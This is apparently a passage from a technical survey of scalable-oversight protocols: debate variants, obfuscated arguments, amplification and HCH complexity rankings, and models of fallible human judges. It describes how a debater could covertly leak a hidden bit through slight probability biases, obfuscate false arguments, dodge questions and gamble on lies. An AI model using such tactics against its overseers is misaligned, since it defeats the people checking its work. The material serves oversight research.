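### Winning honestly while passing on a message

The theorem bounds how often the judge reaches the right verdict, but it doesn't restrict what else the judge picks up from the debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater who wants to win and also to use the transcript to hint at something nobody asked about. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater, Alice, can truthfully show that it is while choosing evidence that points to neglected maintenance as the cause.

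Suppose that, in the protocol for random steps, Alice has a secret bit. She raises every probability she reports by a tiny amount Δ if the bit is 1 and lowers it by Δ if the bit is 0. If Δ is below 1/(2400K), an honest Bob provably almost never objects. Alice's chance of winning is then within 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself would answer "yes". But the bias shifts the simulated coin tosses, and over many rounds the record of those tosses reveals the bit.

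The transcript's information about the bit grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it reaches a fixed fraction of the maximum possible. The proof assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99% and that the bit is uncertain at the start. One passage of the paper gives the growth as ΔT, but the theorem proves Δ²T. The measure covers what someone could infer from the transcript, whether or not the judge notices it.

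With K = 1, the leak becomes substantial only after about six million rounds. But the judge may need about 20 million human answers to settle one dispute, so the protocol saves human effort only on computations longer than that. With these constants, any computation long enough to benefit from the protocol is also long enough to leak the bit.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object to a persistent drift as well as to a single bad probability. The judge then checks the average error over the last W rounds. Under their theorem, an unbiased Alice still wins a true case at least 3/5 of the time, but an Alice whose bias is at least 1/(150K√W) wins at most once in 150 debates. A longer window catches smaller biases but requires more human answers, because the judge has to sample them for every round in the window. Their formulas imply that a window long enough to keep Δ²T below 1 would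 take more human answers than the computation has steps, so debate would no longer reduce the number of answers needed. The theorem also covers only this way of leaking information, and Alice may have others. For example, when a search has several correct results, she can send a message through which one she chooses.

### Solutions that Alice supplies

So far, the debaters have followed a given procedure. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also covers questions where Alice has to propose a solution, such as a research plan with a justification for each part. Alice writes down the solution, which is a witness as in the definition of NP, and the two then debate the procedure for checking it.

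The same bounds apply, with T now the time needed to check the witness. If Alice has a valid witness, she wins. If none exists, Bob only has to run the check on whatever she wrote and find the step where it fails. With a witness, debate can settle any question whose answer people could verify by reading a polynomially long argument, and the judge still needs only a constant number of human judgments if those judgments are consistent. But the bound on Alice's work doesn't include finding the witness. If she can't find one, the judge may rule against a true claim.

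In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving give a reason to think that there is always an argument people can check. Human judgment and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, and under the widely held extended Church-Turing thesis, one can imitate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown. But an AI system might have learned a quick rule of thumb from its entire training data, and a full justification of that rule might be as long as the data.

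### Obfuscated arguments

To avoid writing out a huge argument, Alice could state a few broad claims that together support her answer and expand only the one Bob disputes. They repeat this until a person can settle the dispute. This is called recursive debate, and the halving debate is an example. It fails if Alice can split a false claim so that Bob can't tell which part is false. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano named this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

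In one example, Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters can use the Miller-Rabin test to find out quickly that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The security of RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

A small number shows how the argument works. Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no greater than 92, so she makes four claims:

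| Alice's claim | True or false |
|---|---|
| No factor from 2 to 24 | True |
| No factor from 25 to 47 | True |
| No factor from 48 to 70 | True |
| No factor from 71 to 92 | False, since 8,633 = 89 × 97 |

Here Bob can find the false claim by trying at most 91 divisions. If the number had 600 digits and its two prime factors had about 300 digits each, he could not feasibly do this search. Alice could halve the range about 1,000 times before reaching a single possible factor. If Bob guessed which half to dispute each time, his chance of reaching a factor would be about 1 in 10^300. Otherwise, the debate would end on a number that isn't a factor, and the judge would rule for Alice.

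Bob could say that the argument must be wrong somewhere, but a judge who accepted this would have to accept the same objection to a sound argument. The Miller-Rabin test would settle this question, but recursive debate requires Bob to pick one of Alice's claims. Many other questions have no such test.

The problem also occurs outside cryptography. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note that it arose by itself in the earlier debate experiments, and they take this to suggest that debaters may be drawn to such arguments.

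### What the debaters know and the judge doesn't

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses two oracles to describe the problem. One represents what people can judge and the other what the debaters can judge, and each answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Whenever the human oracle answers "yes" or "no", the debaters' oracle gives the same answer, and it also answers "yes" or "no" to some questions where the human oracle answers "I don't know". A known program can replace any question to the debaters' oracle with a longer computation that consults only the human oracle.

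Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps that only the debaters can judge, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. Writing out every expansion would take a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes the first 1,000 steps, Bob points to one, Alice expands it, and Bob points to one of the new steps. Alice writes only 2,000 steps in total.

This saving depends on the debaters' oracle giving the correct answer at each of Alice's steps. If it returns "I don't know", she can write "yes" or "no" anyway. If she does this at all 1,000 steps and gets one wrong, neither debater knows which, so Bob has to expand them all to be sure of finding it, and the work is back to a million steps.

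In the PSPACE theorem, the honest debater has unlimited computing power, so it can always tell which half of a false claim is false. A debater with limited computing power may be unable to do this when the argument is obfuscated. In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters can still find the false step because Alice writes out an argument in which they can predict the human answer at every step. Recursive debate between systems with limited computing power has neither safeguard, so the honest debater may not find the false step.

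Brown-Cohen and Irving's first idea for a remedy was to let Bob test whether Alice knows what she claims to know. In the example with primes, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor of the result. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she lies. This works only if Bob can make up problems with known answers that Alice can't tell from the real ones.

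Bob can't always make up a problem whose solution he knows. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backward from the output. If the puzzle is to find an input that produces a prescribed output, making up an example with a known solution is as hard as solving one. If Bob may choose the output, he can pick any input and compute the output from it. A reader of the post also objected that the copy could just answer "I don't know" to Bob's problem. The reply was that this answer would count against Alice only if the two problems were about equally hard, and that nobody knew how to make that precise.

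### Estimating where the flaw is

The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives a corrected account of a different remedy, prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true and no longer has to find the false claim. Alice then picks the part where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction.

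Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice now has the burden of finding an error, and she gains almost nothing because she can't name a part where he is far off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth, without using much more computing power than she does.

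The protocol covers questions for which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a program can check in a given time with the help of human judgment. To win when she is right, Alice must also be able to answer every sub-question her argument raises, and the argument must be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each of its parts has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the probability that its conclusion changes is at most ρε.

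For example, Alice might argue from 99 published papers:

| What the conclusion requires | Papers that Alice says support it | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority | 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| A majority | 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| A majority | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Every paper | 99 | 1 | 99 |

In this example, ρ is the number of papers that Alice says support the conclusion, divided by the number of errors needed to overturn it. The last two arguments are fragile, because one mistaken paper is enough to overturn either of them. If Alice is right but has only fragile arguments, the protocol may reject her answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish a sound fragile argument from an obfuscated one. An honest Bob doesn't need stability to win.

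Stability and the Lipschitz condition both limit how much small errors can change a conclusion. The Lipschitz condition applies to the whole computation and to the probabilities of human answers, whereas stability applies each time Alice splits a claim.

Bob's work grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split, so ten parts contribute a factor of about a billion. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure the right verdict on any particular one. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so this is a Stackelberg setting, where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The 2025 version of the main theorem used an incorrect definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and supplied the corrected definition given here.

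### A debate that penalises fragile arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same kind of stable argument with simpler rules and a stronger guarantee. All parties first agree on how the answers to the parts determine the answer to the whole, for example by majority. The debate then repeats these steps:

1. Alice splits the claim into parts and states an answer for each.
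2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, she loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one part at random, and the debate continues on that part.

After a fixed number of levels, a person checks the single claim that is left. Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are false. If she says that 66 of 99 papers support a false conclusion, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of picking a false answer is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%.

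Some parts should be more likely to be picked than others, so Li and colleagues set the probabilities with a measure called *fractional block sensitivity*. Bob gives each part a weight such that every set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights is ρ. With the 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the errors are enough to overturn the conclusion, and Bob picks a part in proportion to the weights with the smallest sum, he picks a false part with probability at least 1/ρ.

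Over d levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With five levels of 66 papers out of 99, this bound is about 1 in 880, so roughly 2,600 debates would catch the false answer 95% of the time. The full tree has 99^5 (about 9.5 billion) claims at the bottom.

Here, each debater does best by playing honestly on every individual question, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds only on average, and Bob's strategy is tailored to his opponent. Alice must still be able to answer every part correctly and find a stable way to split the claim. Bob's calculation in step 2 may be slow if the rule for combining answers is complicated, because the number of sets of errors to consider can double with each added part. For a majority vote, the calculation is just a division.

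The halving debate gains nothing from this method. A claim about T steps is true only if both halves are, so ρ is 2 at each level. With log T levels, ρ^d is 2^(log T), which equals T. The same problem arises with mathematical proofs and with contracts in which every clause matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical claims in a form that a computer can check, and debating only the claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

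Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose every split of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ, every claim at the bottom requires a different human judgment, and human judgment is a black box. To be right 90% of the time, Bob and the judge together must then consult that judgment at least 0.8ρ^d times, which is about 700 times in the example with five levels. This is consistent with the single human question in doubly-efficient debate, because the bound also counts Bob's own predictions of what people would say. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge has less to do because the debaters go through the entire argument.

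The lower bound applies only when the parties can consult human judgment but not inspect it. Interactive proofs can achieve more by working with a formula, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do this with a person, since it would amount to reading the code of human judgment. They think it more plausible that someone could replace the complete black box with a weaker assumption about human judgment, or find a way for Bob to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

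## Which complexity classes do amplification and other oversight proposals reach?

In a recursive debate, Alice splits a claim into parts, and the debate follows only the part that Bob disputes. Other proposals for supervising AI systems also break hard questions into easier ones, but without two opposing debaters. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) ranks several of them by the complexity class they can reach, and most now rank above debate. Much of the difference depends on how long a chain of subquestions each proof allows and whether the human may rely on the model's own answers.

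### Amplification and HCH

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a training method called iterated amplification. A person, H, gets a question that is too hard to answer alone. H breaks it into subquestions, copies of a model answer them, and H combines their answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer. In the next round H has better copies to consult, so the model learns from better answers.

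Suppose H is asked to find the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. H can ask the copies about parts of the document instead of reading it, and the copies can split those questions further until each one depends on a few facts.

At first the model answers at random, so it learns to answer only the questions H can answer unaided. Once it can answer those, H can use its help to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those too.

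Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. A hand-written program stood in for H. The model learned the tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, but needed about twice as much computation per question. Amplification used tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, while direct training used tens of millions of correct answers. Because the program always knew how to break up a question, the experiment gives no evidence that people can do this for real questions.

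Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes the ideal limit of this process. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In weak HCH the copies exchange only short text, while in strong HCH they can also exchange pointers, which are short references to text of any length.

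This definition doesn't always determine an answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, any answer fits the definition. When a reader raised the problem, Christiano agreed that HCH is uniquely defined only if the questions are well-founded, meaning that every chain of subquestions ends.

The same reader also asked what HCH could achieve with ten levels of people, each with one day to think and up to ten questions to ask. Christiano guessed that it could go roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, if the people could use pointers. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years.

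### Recursive reward modelling

In reward modelling, a person scores an AI system's outputs, a second model learns to predict the scores, and the system learns to maximise the predicted score. This works only if the person can judge the outputs. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed giving the person assistants trained in the same way on easier tasks. To judge a fantasy novel, for example, a person could use assistants that summarise the plot, check the spelling and assess the characters. With this help, the person can train a better system, which can then assist with a harder task. Leike and colleagues call this recursive reward modelling and consider it a form of amplification.

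Approval-based amplification is similar. H consults copies of the model to score its answer, and the model learns to maximise that score.

Leike and colleagues compared their method to the polynomial hierarchy. One system proposes a behaviour x, an assistant responds with y, and the user judges x with the help of y, which resembles the formula ∃x ∀y. Each further assistant adds another "there exists" or "for all". They noted that mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with finitely many alternations between the two, and concluded that the method might cover a very general range of tasks. But the quantifiers in those statements may range over infinitely many objects, such as all whole numbers. If the user is a fast algorithm and the behaviours are polynomially long, a fixed number of alternations reaches only one fixed level of the hierarchy.

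### Market making

Hubinger proposed a different method in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model, M, predicts what a person will conclude about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. Another model, Adv, looks for an argument that will change M's prediction as much as possible. The two models repeat this until the prediction stops changing. Users then keep M and discard Adv.

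Suppose M predicts a 70% chance that the person will answer "yes". Adv presents an argument, and M lowers its prediction to 30%. Adv's reward depends on the size of this change, while M's depends on how well it predicted the person's final answer. M acts like a market maker who sets a price, and Adv like a trader who profits by moving it. Once M's prediction is stable, Adv has no argument left that would change it.

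Adv must care only about its reward for the current step. Otherwise it could release its information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger notes that Christiano had, for this reason, rejected an earlier proposal by Katja Grace to pay a liar for changing your mind. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) builds a market of this kind with language models as traders. It allows for traders that can't see past information, which is meant to prevent long-term scheming.

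### What it means to access a class

Hubinger models the human as a polynomial-time algorithm that can consult the model during training, and puts no limit on the model's computing power. A proposal *accesses* a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy under which any optimal model answers every question correctly. An optimal model does as well as possible on its training objective, given the human's strategy.

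The human needs to know that the model is optimal but doesn't need to be able to check its answers. Debate also relies on optimal play to reach PSPACE. Without it, a polynomial-time judge could rely only on answers it can check itself, which would limit it to problems in NP.

Imitation learning, in which a model copies the human, reaches P, because a perfect copy of a polynomial-time algorithm can solve the same problems as the original.

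### How debate compares with amplification

Irving and colleagues discovered debate while trying to understand amplification. They matched each method to a description of PSPACE. Debate corresponds to polynomial-length games between two opponents, and amplification corresponds to polynomial-depth recursion, in which questions lead to subquestions for polynomially many levels.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes amplification as having three parts: one that answers questions, one that asks subquestions and one that combines the answers. The part that answers is like a debater, and the part that combines is like the judge. The part that asks subquestions learns from people, whereas in debate, Bob learns by playing against the other debater, Alice. So amplification, unlike debate, needs people who can think of the right subquestions.

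This gives debate an advantage when only a few rounds are possible. As in the earlier holiday example, two statements are enough to find the best of 1,024 destinations if the judge can compare any two. Amplification needs a tree of people ten levels deep, with each person comparing two places. Irving and colleagues point out that the advantage disappears if the part that asks subquestions learns to expose inconsistencies in the answers, as Bob does.

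Debate also trains on one verdict for the whole game, while amplification trains on feedback for each step. Christiano and colleagues note that in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, whereas a debater answers subquestions while defending a position on the original question.

### How weak HCH reaches PSPACE

Suppose a program uses polynomial memory and runs for 2^100 steps. H receives the question "Starting from this snapshot of the program's memory, what will the snapshot be after t steps?" The recursion works like this:

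1. H asks a copy what the snapshot will be after t/2 steps.
2. H gives that answer to a second copy and asks what the snapshot will be after another t/2 steps.
3. H returns the second copy's answer.
4. A copy whose question covers only one step works it out directly.

The tree is 100 levels deep, and the copies at the bottom carry out all 2^100 steps. A halving debate about the same program checks only one step. Each copy does little work, because the snapshots have polynomial length.

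If the tree has polynomial depth, HCH can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because the depth-first search that keeps debate within PSPACE works here too. The search stores only the notes of the people waiting for an answer, who form a single chain from the top of the tree.

Hubinger's own proof uses a chain of people instead of a branching tree. H runs one step of the program and hands the next snapshot to a single copy of H, who runs the next step, and so on until the program halts. This is simpler, but the chain may be 2^100 people long.

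### How weak HCH reaches EXP

A program that runs for 2^100 steps may also use about 2^100 tape cells, and then a snapshot is too long for anyone to read. H can instead ask "What is in tape cell i at time t?", since i and t take only about 100 bits each. As in the exponentially long debates described earlier, the content of a cell depends only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier. H asks three copies about those cells and works out the answer from their replies. At time 0 the copies look up the program's input.

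To find out whether the program accepts, H asks about the cell that holds the program's answer at the last step. Each question is about an earlier time than the question that led to it, so every chain of questions ends, but a chain may be 2^100 questions long. Halving can't shorten the chains, because the copies would have to pass each other whole snapshots.

Hubinger published this result in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), six days after his first ranking. His version gives a cell's position relative to the machine's reading head. It has two small errors that don't affect the result. It starts the machine on an empty tape instead of one that holds the input, and in one case it returns a cell's old symbol instead of the one the machine wrote over it.

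Weak HCH can't go beyond EXP if the questions are well-founded. Each question's length must be polynomial in the length of the original question, so there are only exponentially many questions. A program could fill in a table of answers, as with the positions in exponentially long debates, starting with the questions H can answer without help.

The same strategy works for approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling. H works out an answer with the help of copies of the model, then scores the model's answer by how close it is to H's own. The optimal model therefore gives the answer H would have reached. In *An overview of 11 proposals*, Hubinger unrolls recursive reward modelling into a similar tree of people and models.

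The two published answers for amplification, PSPACE and EXP, are both right because they apply to trees of different depths. Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result is for polynomial depth, and Hubinger's EXP result is for exponential depth. If a tree of polynomial depth could always replace one of exponential depth, PSPACE would equal EXP, which most complexity theorists consider false.

### How strong HCH reaches every decidable problem

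In strong HCH, H can pass on a pointer to a long text without reading the text. Hubinger uses pointers to store a Turing machine's whole tape. Each cell holds one symbol and pointers to the cells on either side. To run one step, H reads the symbol under the machine's head, replaces it, follows a pointer to the next cell, and hands the new position to another copy of H. Each step takes H the same effort however long the tape is.

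The tape can therefore grow without limit, and the chain of people can be as long as the program takes to finish. Strong HCH can solve every problem in R, the class of problems that some program always answers correctly after a finite time. If the questions are well-founded, it can't solve any others, since a program could do the work of everyone in the tree.

Pointers also make shallow trees more powerful. With the halving method, H could pass a pointer to a snapshot instead of the snapshot itself, so 100 levels would be enough for any program that runs for 2^100 steps, even one with a huge memory. A tree of polynomial depth contains at most exponentially many people, each doing polynomial work, so it can't solve problems outside EXP.

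| What the copies can exchange | Polynomial depth | Any depth, if every chain ends |
|---|---|---|
| Short text (weak HCH) | PSPACE | EXP |
| Short text and pointers (strong HCH) | EXP | R |

### The ranking of July 2020

Hubinger's first ranking appeared on 16 July 2020, and *Weak HCH accesses EXP* updated it on 22 July:

| Proposal | 16 July | 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | P | P |
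| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Imitative amplification with weak HCH | PSPACE | EXP |
| Approval-based amplification | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |
| Imitative amplification with strong HCH | R | R |
| Market making with pointers | R | R |

Three proposals moved up the ranking in six days because Hubinger found that his proof for market making also applied to them. The proposals themselves had not changed. He describes the new proofs in the first ranking as lower bounds, so a proposal may be more powerful than its place in that ranking indicates. He was reasonably confident in those proofs but noted that he isn't a complexity theorist.

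Some of the entries are already as high as their rules allow. Polynomial-length debate can't go beyond PSPACE, and weak HCH can't go beyond EXP if its questions are well-founded. The entry for cross-examination is probably too low, since cross-examination also decides every problem in co-NEXP. The list also leaves out debate with pointers, which reaches RE, a class that strictly contains R.

The gap between debate and weak HCH comes from different assumptions about length. Debate's entry assumes polynomially many statements, while weak HCH's allows an exponentially long chain of subquestions. Both reach PSPACE if limited to polynomial length. With exponential length, both reach EXP, provided the debate's judge has polynomial memory.

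### Whether the human may trust the model

The proofs also differ in what the human can consult. The judge in the PSPACE theorem sees only the question and the transcript, but H in weak HCH relies on the model's answers to other questions. Market making can be set up either way, and the complexity class it reaches depends on which version is used.

A reader of *AI safety via market making* argued that market making reaches only NP, because Adv has to find a short argument that the person can check. For example, if the task is to sum a million numbers and the person can add only two at a time, a debate that halves the list each round needs about 20 rounds. Adv would have to take the person through about a million additions, since the person has no reason to believe Adv's claim about the sum of half the list.

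Hubinger replied that Adv's argument could cite M's own predictions. For the list 3, 5, 2 and 7, the argument can be that M predicts 8 for the first half and 9 for the second, and that 8 + 9 = 17. This would change the person's mind if M had predicted any other total, so M must answer 17 if no argument can shift its predictions. The same reasoning shows that M's predictions for the halves must be right, since the person can check those sums directly. Longer lists work the same way, one level of halving at a time. Hubinger's proof that market making reaches EXP applies this idea to questions about tape cells.

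The reader objected that the argument could be circular. Adv might justify 8 − 5 = 2 by citing M's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify 2 + 5 = 8 by citing M's prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. Hubinger answered that, in principle, the person can avoid this for any computable question by accepting only arguments that cite simpler questions. The reader doubted that people could do this in practice, because for many real questions it isn't clear what counts as simpler.

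Another objection was that debate would also reach R if the judge could trust the debaters' answers to smaller questions. Hubinger replied that he had tried to prove such a result and failed, because a person can judge only arguments of polynomial length. But this limit matters only if the judge has to rely on the transcript. A judge who could ask the debaters' model about the three earlier cells, as H does in weak HCH, would work out the correct content of the disputed cell and rule for the debater who had stated it. Each debater would then do best by answering correctly, and debate would reach EXP without any arguments. With pointers, the same method would reach R. Debate therefore ranks lower partly because of a restriction that the other proofs don't impose.

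### What optimal models leave out

The ranking assumes that training has already produced an optimal model. The amplification proofs differ greatly in how much training that might take. If each round adds one level to the tree that the model imitates, the halving strategy needs about 100 rounds for a program of 2^100 steps. The strategy based on tape cells needs about 2^100 rounds, which no training process could complete, so its extra power is out of reach in practice. Mistakes may also build up from level to level. Leike and colleagues leave open whether this would happen in recursive reward modelling, or whether training could correct the mistakes.

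Assuming unlimited models also hides differences between proposals in the same class. Imitative and approval-based amplification are both listed as EXP, but Christiano's intuition was that a version of HCH trained to maximise a person's evaluation could probably match the abilities of the underlying learning system, while versions based on predicting the person probably couldn't.

Market making also raises the question of whether training would settle on the optimal model. In one example from the discussion of *AI safety via market making*, M and Adv can see 1,000 coins, and a person who can look at only one coin at a time wants to know how many are heads. The person counts the heads seen so far and assumes that half of the remaining coins are heads, so each coin Adv reveals moves the estimate up or down by half a coin.

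If M reported the true number from the start, Adv could never change M's prediction and would get no reward. But if Adv reveals one random coin at a time, and M learns to predict the person's estimate, Adv gets a reward at every step. The reader who gave the example concluded that training might never lead M to report the truth. Hubinger objected that this strategy works only if Adv considers how its own habits shape M's predictions, which it wouldn't do if it cared only about the current step. The reader still guessed that M wouldn't learn to report the truth, and suggested testing this with a simple program.

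## Can a person stand in for the polynomial-time judge?

The classes in these rankings describe what H can decide, and H is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. The rankings apply to human oversight only if a person can take H's place. Some researchers have added human error to the mathematics. Others have run debates with people, or language models weaker than the debaters, as judges and counted how often the judge was right.

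### One judge for every question

The PSPACE theorem lets us choose a different judge H for each problem, but a person is one fixed judge who has to rule on contracts, proofs and physics puzzles.

A single fixed judge H is enough for all of PSPACE, because a fast program can translate any PSPACE problem into a quantified Boolean formula and H can evaluate the formula. A patient person could do H's job for a small formula. But H may take longer on longer questions, while a person has the same few hours however long the question is. If H runs for n² steps, it takes 10^12 steps on a question of a million symbols. And nobody has a way to translate a question like "Should we interview Eve?" into a formula, where the answer depends on a person's judgment of her CV.

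Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that once a judge is capable enough, only the debaters' abilities limit debate. They don't know whether people are capable enough. If people fall short on some kind of question, a debate could end with a debater admitting ignorance, which is harmless, or with a successful lie, which could be disastrous.

### Judges who make mistakes

H has no opinions before the debate starts, but people do. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed. Asked whether American policy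 in the 1970s restricted an existing market or funded exploratory research, this person will probably choose the research, which is wrong.

Training doesn't remove such errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites evidence that even trained judges are swayed by irrelevant starting figures and make mistakes with statistics. Pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

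H also applies the rules exactly. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading. Under the rules of debate she should win, but Irving and colleagues worry that a person may still believe the moving point and rule for Bob.

Researchers have suggested several remedies for human judges' errors. The majority verdict of several judges may be more accurate than one judge's, and better judges' votes could count for more. Changing the wording of questions may help, since people can score higher on science tests when the instructions ask what is known rather than what they believe. People may also judge better with practice, and it may be enough to identify the questions they judge badly and leave those out.

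### A reason to gamble

The polynomial-time judge H is deterministic, so it always gives the same verdict on the same transcript. Under optimal play, the debater on the wrong side loses whatever it says, and taking a risk gains it nothing. A judge who sometimes errs gives that debater a reason to take risks. Suppose Alice is behind and would lose narrowly by arguing carefully, but the judge would believe a bold lie one time in five. Only winning counts, so the lie is her best move. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight that will probably make the defeat worse but might win the game.

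The model with H can't represent this choice, so it can't show which debate rules discourage it. One possible rule replaces the verdict with a score between −1 and 1. Suppose the careful argument earns Alice −0.1, while the lie earns 0.5 when it works and −0.9 when it fails. The lie then averages −0.62, so she does better by arguing carefully. However, this rule requires more information from the judge. It may also discourage useful gambles, such as a losing debater's search for a subtle argument that turns out to matter.

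### Arguments that people can't follow or split

A debate might concern a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. The judge knows hardly any of the terms, so the debaters have to narrow the dispute to a step the judge can check by its form alone. For example, a judge who has never heard of a functor can see that if left adjoints are unique, forgetful functors are unique, and the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, then the free functor must be unique too. Alice can't keep rejecting earlier statements, because by naming the first mistake she accepted everything before it. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, since nobody knows whether people can check such steps reliably when a debater is trying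 to get them to accept a false one.

Length causes a similar problem. Suppose a debate has 100 statements and the judge can keep only three in mind at a time. In theory this is enough for PSPACE, because the judge of a halving debate needs only the claim now in dispute and the reply to it. But a person who has lost track of the argument may still make more mistakes. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If it is still switching between the two sides at the end, the debate isn't working.

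Some judgments may not split into small steps. Judging Eve's CV, for example, means weighing its strengths and weaknesses together, but a debate follows one line of argument. One debater could sum up the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, but Irving and colleagues don't know whether it works in general.

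The debates between people at OpenAI in 2019 ran into this difficulty. Barnes and colleagues report that a dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. For example, someone might argue that a price which rises by 20% and then falls by 20% is back where it started. Both changes are real, and the error is in how they combine. An opponent who checks only the individual claims will find nothing false.

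Dishonest debaters also avoided questions. In a debate about melting ice, one was asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The debater asked what "varying" meant and then posed a different question. An H that followed the rules would note that the original question had not been answered. The human judges found it hard to keep track, and the debates didn't work reliably even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

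### A model with two error rates

Zhang and colleagues allow for a judge who makes mistakes. Their setting has one language model and one person, with no second debater. The model makes a claim, and the person asks for details and checks them.

In their main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as "Lee's two sessions do not overlap". The organiser then picks requirements at random and compares each with the original records. Three numbers describe such a check:

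- **q** is an upper limit on how often a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly. With 100 requirements, at least one of them broken, q is 0.99.
- **c** is a lower limit on how often the person does the check correctly.
- **a** is a lower limit on how often an honest model supplies what the check needs.

A false claim fails whenever the person works correctly and the check hits the flaw, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). It therefore passes with probability at most p = 1 − c(1 − q).

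The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by p after every passed check. They accept the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the error rate they will tolerate for false claims. They reject it if a check fails or time runs out first.

With these rules, the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the model says. Each check multiplies a false claim's score by 1/p with probability at most p, and otherwise sets it to 0. The score therefore can't rise above 1 on average, so it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. If the person requires K passed checks to accept a claim, they accept a true claim from an honest model with probability at least (a × c)^K, assuming a and c are the same for every check.

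Extra checks catch more false claims, but each one is also another chance for a true claim to fail by accident. Suppose the organiser does each check correctly 90% of the time and wants δ to be 5%. Then p is 0.991, and the claim has to pass 332 checks. Even if the model always answers perfectly, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is 0.9^332, which is practically zero. To accept good schedules 90% of the time, the organiser could make only about one mistake in 2,800 checks. If an opponent had found the conflict and named it, the organiser would need only one check.

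Random checks do better when each one is likely to expose an error. Suppose the model claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. The person can redo the whole multiplication, or use a test by Freivalds that multiplies the tables by a random column of 0s and 1s and compares the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods, allowing the same total effort for each and aiming to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones:

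| Method | Person does each check correctly | Wrong product accepted | Right product accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redo the whole multiplication | 93.8% | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |
| Five random tests | About 99.1% | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |

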